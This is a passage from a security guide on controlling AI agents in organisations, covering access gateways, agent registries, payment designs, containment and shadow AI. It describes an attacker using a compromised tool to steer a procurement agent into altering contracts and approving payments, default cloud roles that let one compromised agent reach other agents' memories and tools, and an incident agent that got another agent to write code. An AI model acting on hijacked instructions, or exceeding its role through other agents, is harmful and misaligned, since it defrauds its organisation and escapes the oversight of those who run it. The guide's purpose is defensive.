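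### A bank with several hundred agents

With hundreds of agents, the main difficulty is keeping track of what each one can access. Suppose a bank has 300 agents with five tools each. Somebody has to approve 1,500 grants of access, and if 2% of them are too broad, as many as 30 agents can do something they shouldn't. A central gateway that denies calls by default puts the grants in one place, where the bank can find and fix these mistakes, though the gateway won't correct them itself.

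The agencies recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. The bank should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running and refuse access to any that aren't listed. This catches agents still running from a pilot project after its owner has left.

Their guidance describes a scenario that matters to banks. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its payments, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the agent's identity.

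A gateway with a payment limit would reduce the losses but might still approve a false invoice. For payments, an orchestrated program is safer. The agent can propose an invoice number, and the program takes the payee and the amount from the contract system, which the agent can't edit. An employee who didn't start the request approves anything unusual. The bank therefore needs more than one design:

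| Agents' work | Suitable design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing public company reports | Direct, in a sandbox without customer data | The steps vary and there is little to steal |
| Helping staff with customers' accounts | Proxy, with a credential for one customer | Many agents share the same systems |
| Paying suppliers | Orchestrated, with independent approval | The steps are known and money is hard to recover |

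Default settings can undo this separation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that default roles on AWS's AgentCore platform let an attacker who had compromised one agent read the memories of every other agent in the same account and run their code tools. AWS has since added a warning that these roles are for development and testing. The bank should write its own roles and keep payment agents in a separate account with their own gateway, so that an intruder in the research department's systems cannot get payment keys from them.

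The advice conflicts on whether software or a person should stop a misbehaving agent. The SANS and AWS guidance favours circuit breakers that suspend an agent without waiting for a person. Anthropic's guide, in Pomerium's summary, leaves decisions about containment to people. OpenAI allows automatic responses if the company has approved them in advance and their effects are narrow. A bank can decide most cases by considering how much harm a false alarm would do. Software can suspend one research agent at once, since it is easy to restart, but a person should decide whether to halt all supplier payments.

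Detection takes time to set up. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms, beginning with the riskiest agents. Those agents run without good alarms during that period, so the bank should let them propose payments but not make them.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

An organisation chooses a design for a particular set of tools, data and readers, and these change. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gets new tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. Each of the four organisations could easily make such a change without noticing its importance:

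| Change | New risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The architects let the assistant send e-mail | Private files can leave without a person's involvement | Keep to drafts, or restrict the recipients |
| The software company gives its agent production logs | Customers' data and customers' text both enter the context | Filter the logs and close outgoing connections |
| The hospital accepts attachments | Text from people other than the patient reaches the model | Have staff read them, or extract only fixed fields |
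| A bank's supplier updates a connector | A read-only tool may gain the power to change records | Block new functions until their owner approves them |

Connector updates are the easiest changes to miss because they can change the risk without anyone at the bank doing anything. A default-deny gateway blocks any new function an update adds, since no existing rule permits it. The architects have no gateway, so somebody has to check the connector settings after each update.

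Two small permissions can also be dangerous together. OpenAI advises testing tools in combination, because a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass controls that work well on each tool separately. A new model also calls for a new review, even if nothing else has changed. Anthropic learned this when its incident agent got another agent to write code.

If a new tool only reads public information, one person can review and approve it in minutes. If it adds the last of Willison's three properties to an agent that already has the other two, the organisation should consider moving the task to a stricter design.

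### When staff use unapproved tools instead

The main objection to strict controls is that they can lead to shadow adoption, where staff use AI tools without the organisation's approval. Clinton and OpenAI both warn of this. A nurse who pastes a patient's message into her personal chatbot account sends it to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. The message doesn't pass through any gateway, and the hospital can't switch off the account.

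Some evidence suggests that this is expensive. Help Net Security cites 2025 IBM research in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Unapproved tools may not have caused the extra cost, since a company that can't control its staff's software may have other weaknesses. The research also doesn't show that strict rules drove people to those tools, because some of the companies may have had no approved tool at all.

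The objection is strongest against controls that staff encounter all day, such as repeated approval prompts. Staff don't notice many of the most effective controls, such as an agent credential that expires after ten minutes or a database that returns only the record an employee needs. Loosening these controls would do little to make the approved tool more attractive.

Refusals are more visible. OpenAI advises telling the people who run an agent which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Companies can also give staff a legitimate way to build what they need. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see them. Clinton, whose employer sells the approved alternative, blames most unapproved use on slow official channels, but the remedy doesn't require buying that particular product.

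The hospital should still refuse some requests, such as letting an agent search every patient's record, even if a doctor might otherwise use a private account. It can offer a quick tool for the permitted task, train staff on what they may not paste elsewhere, and keep long-lived database keys off their computers so that an unapproved agent can't connect by itself. It should also measure how long staff wait for a decision on a new tool. If they wait six weeks but can install an unapproved tool in minutes, faster reviews will probably protect more data than another rule would.
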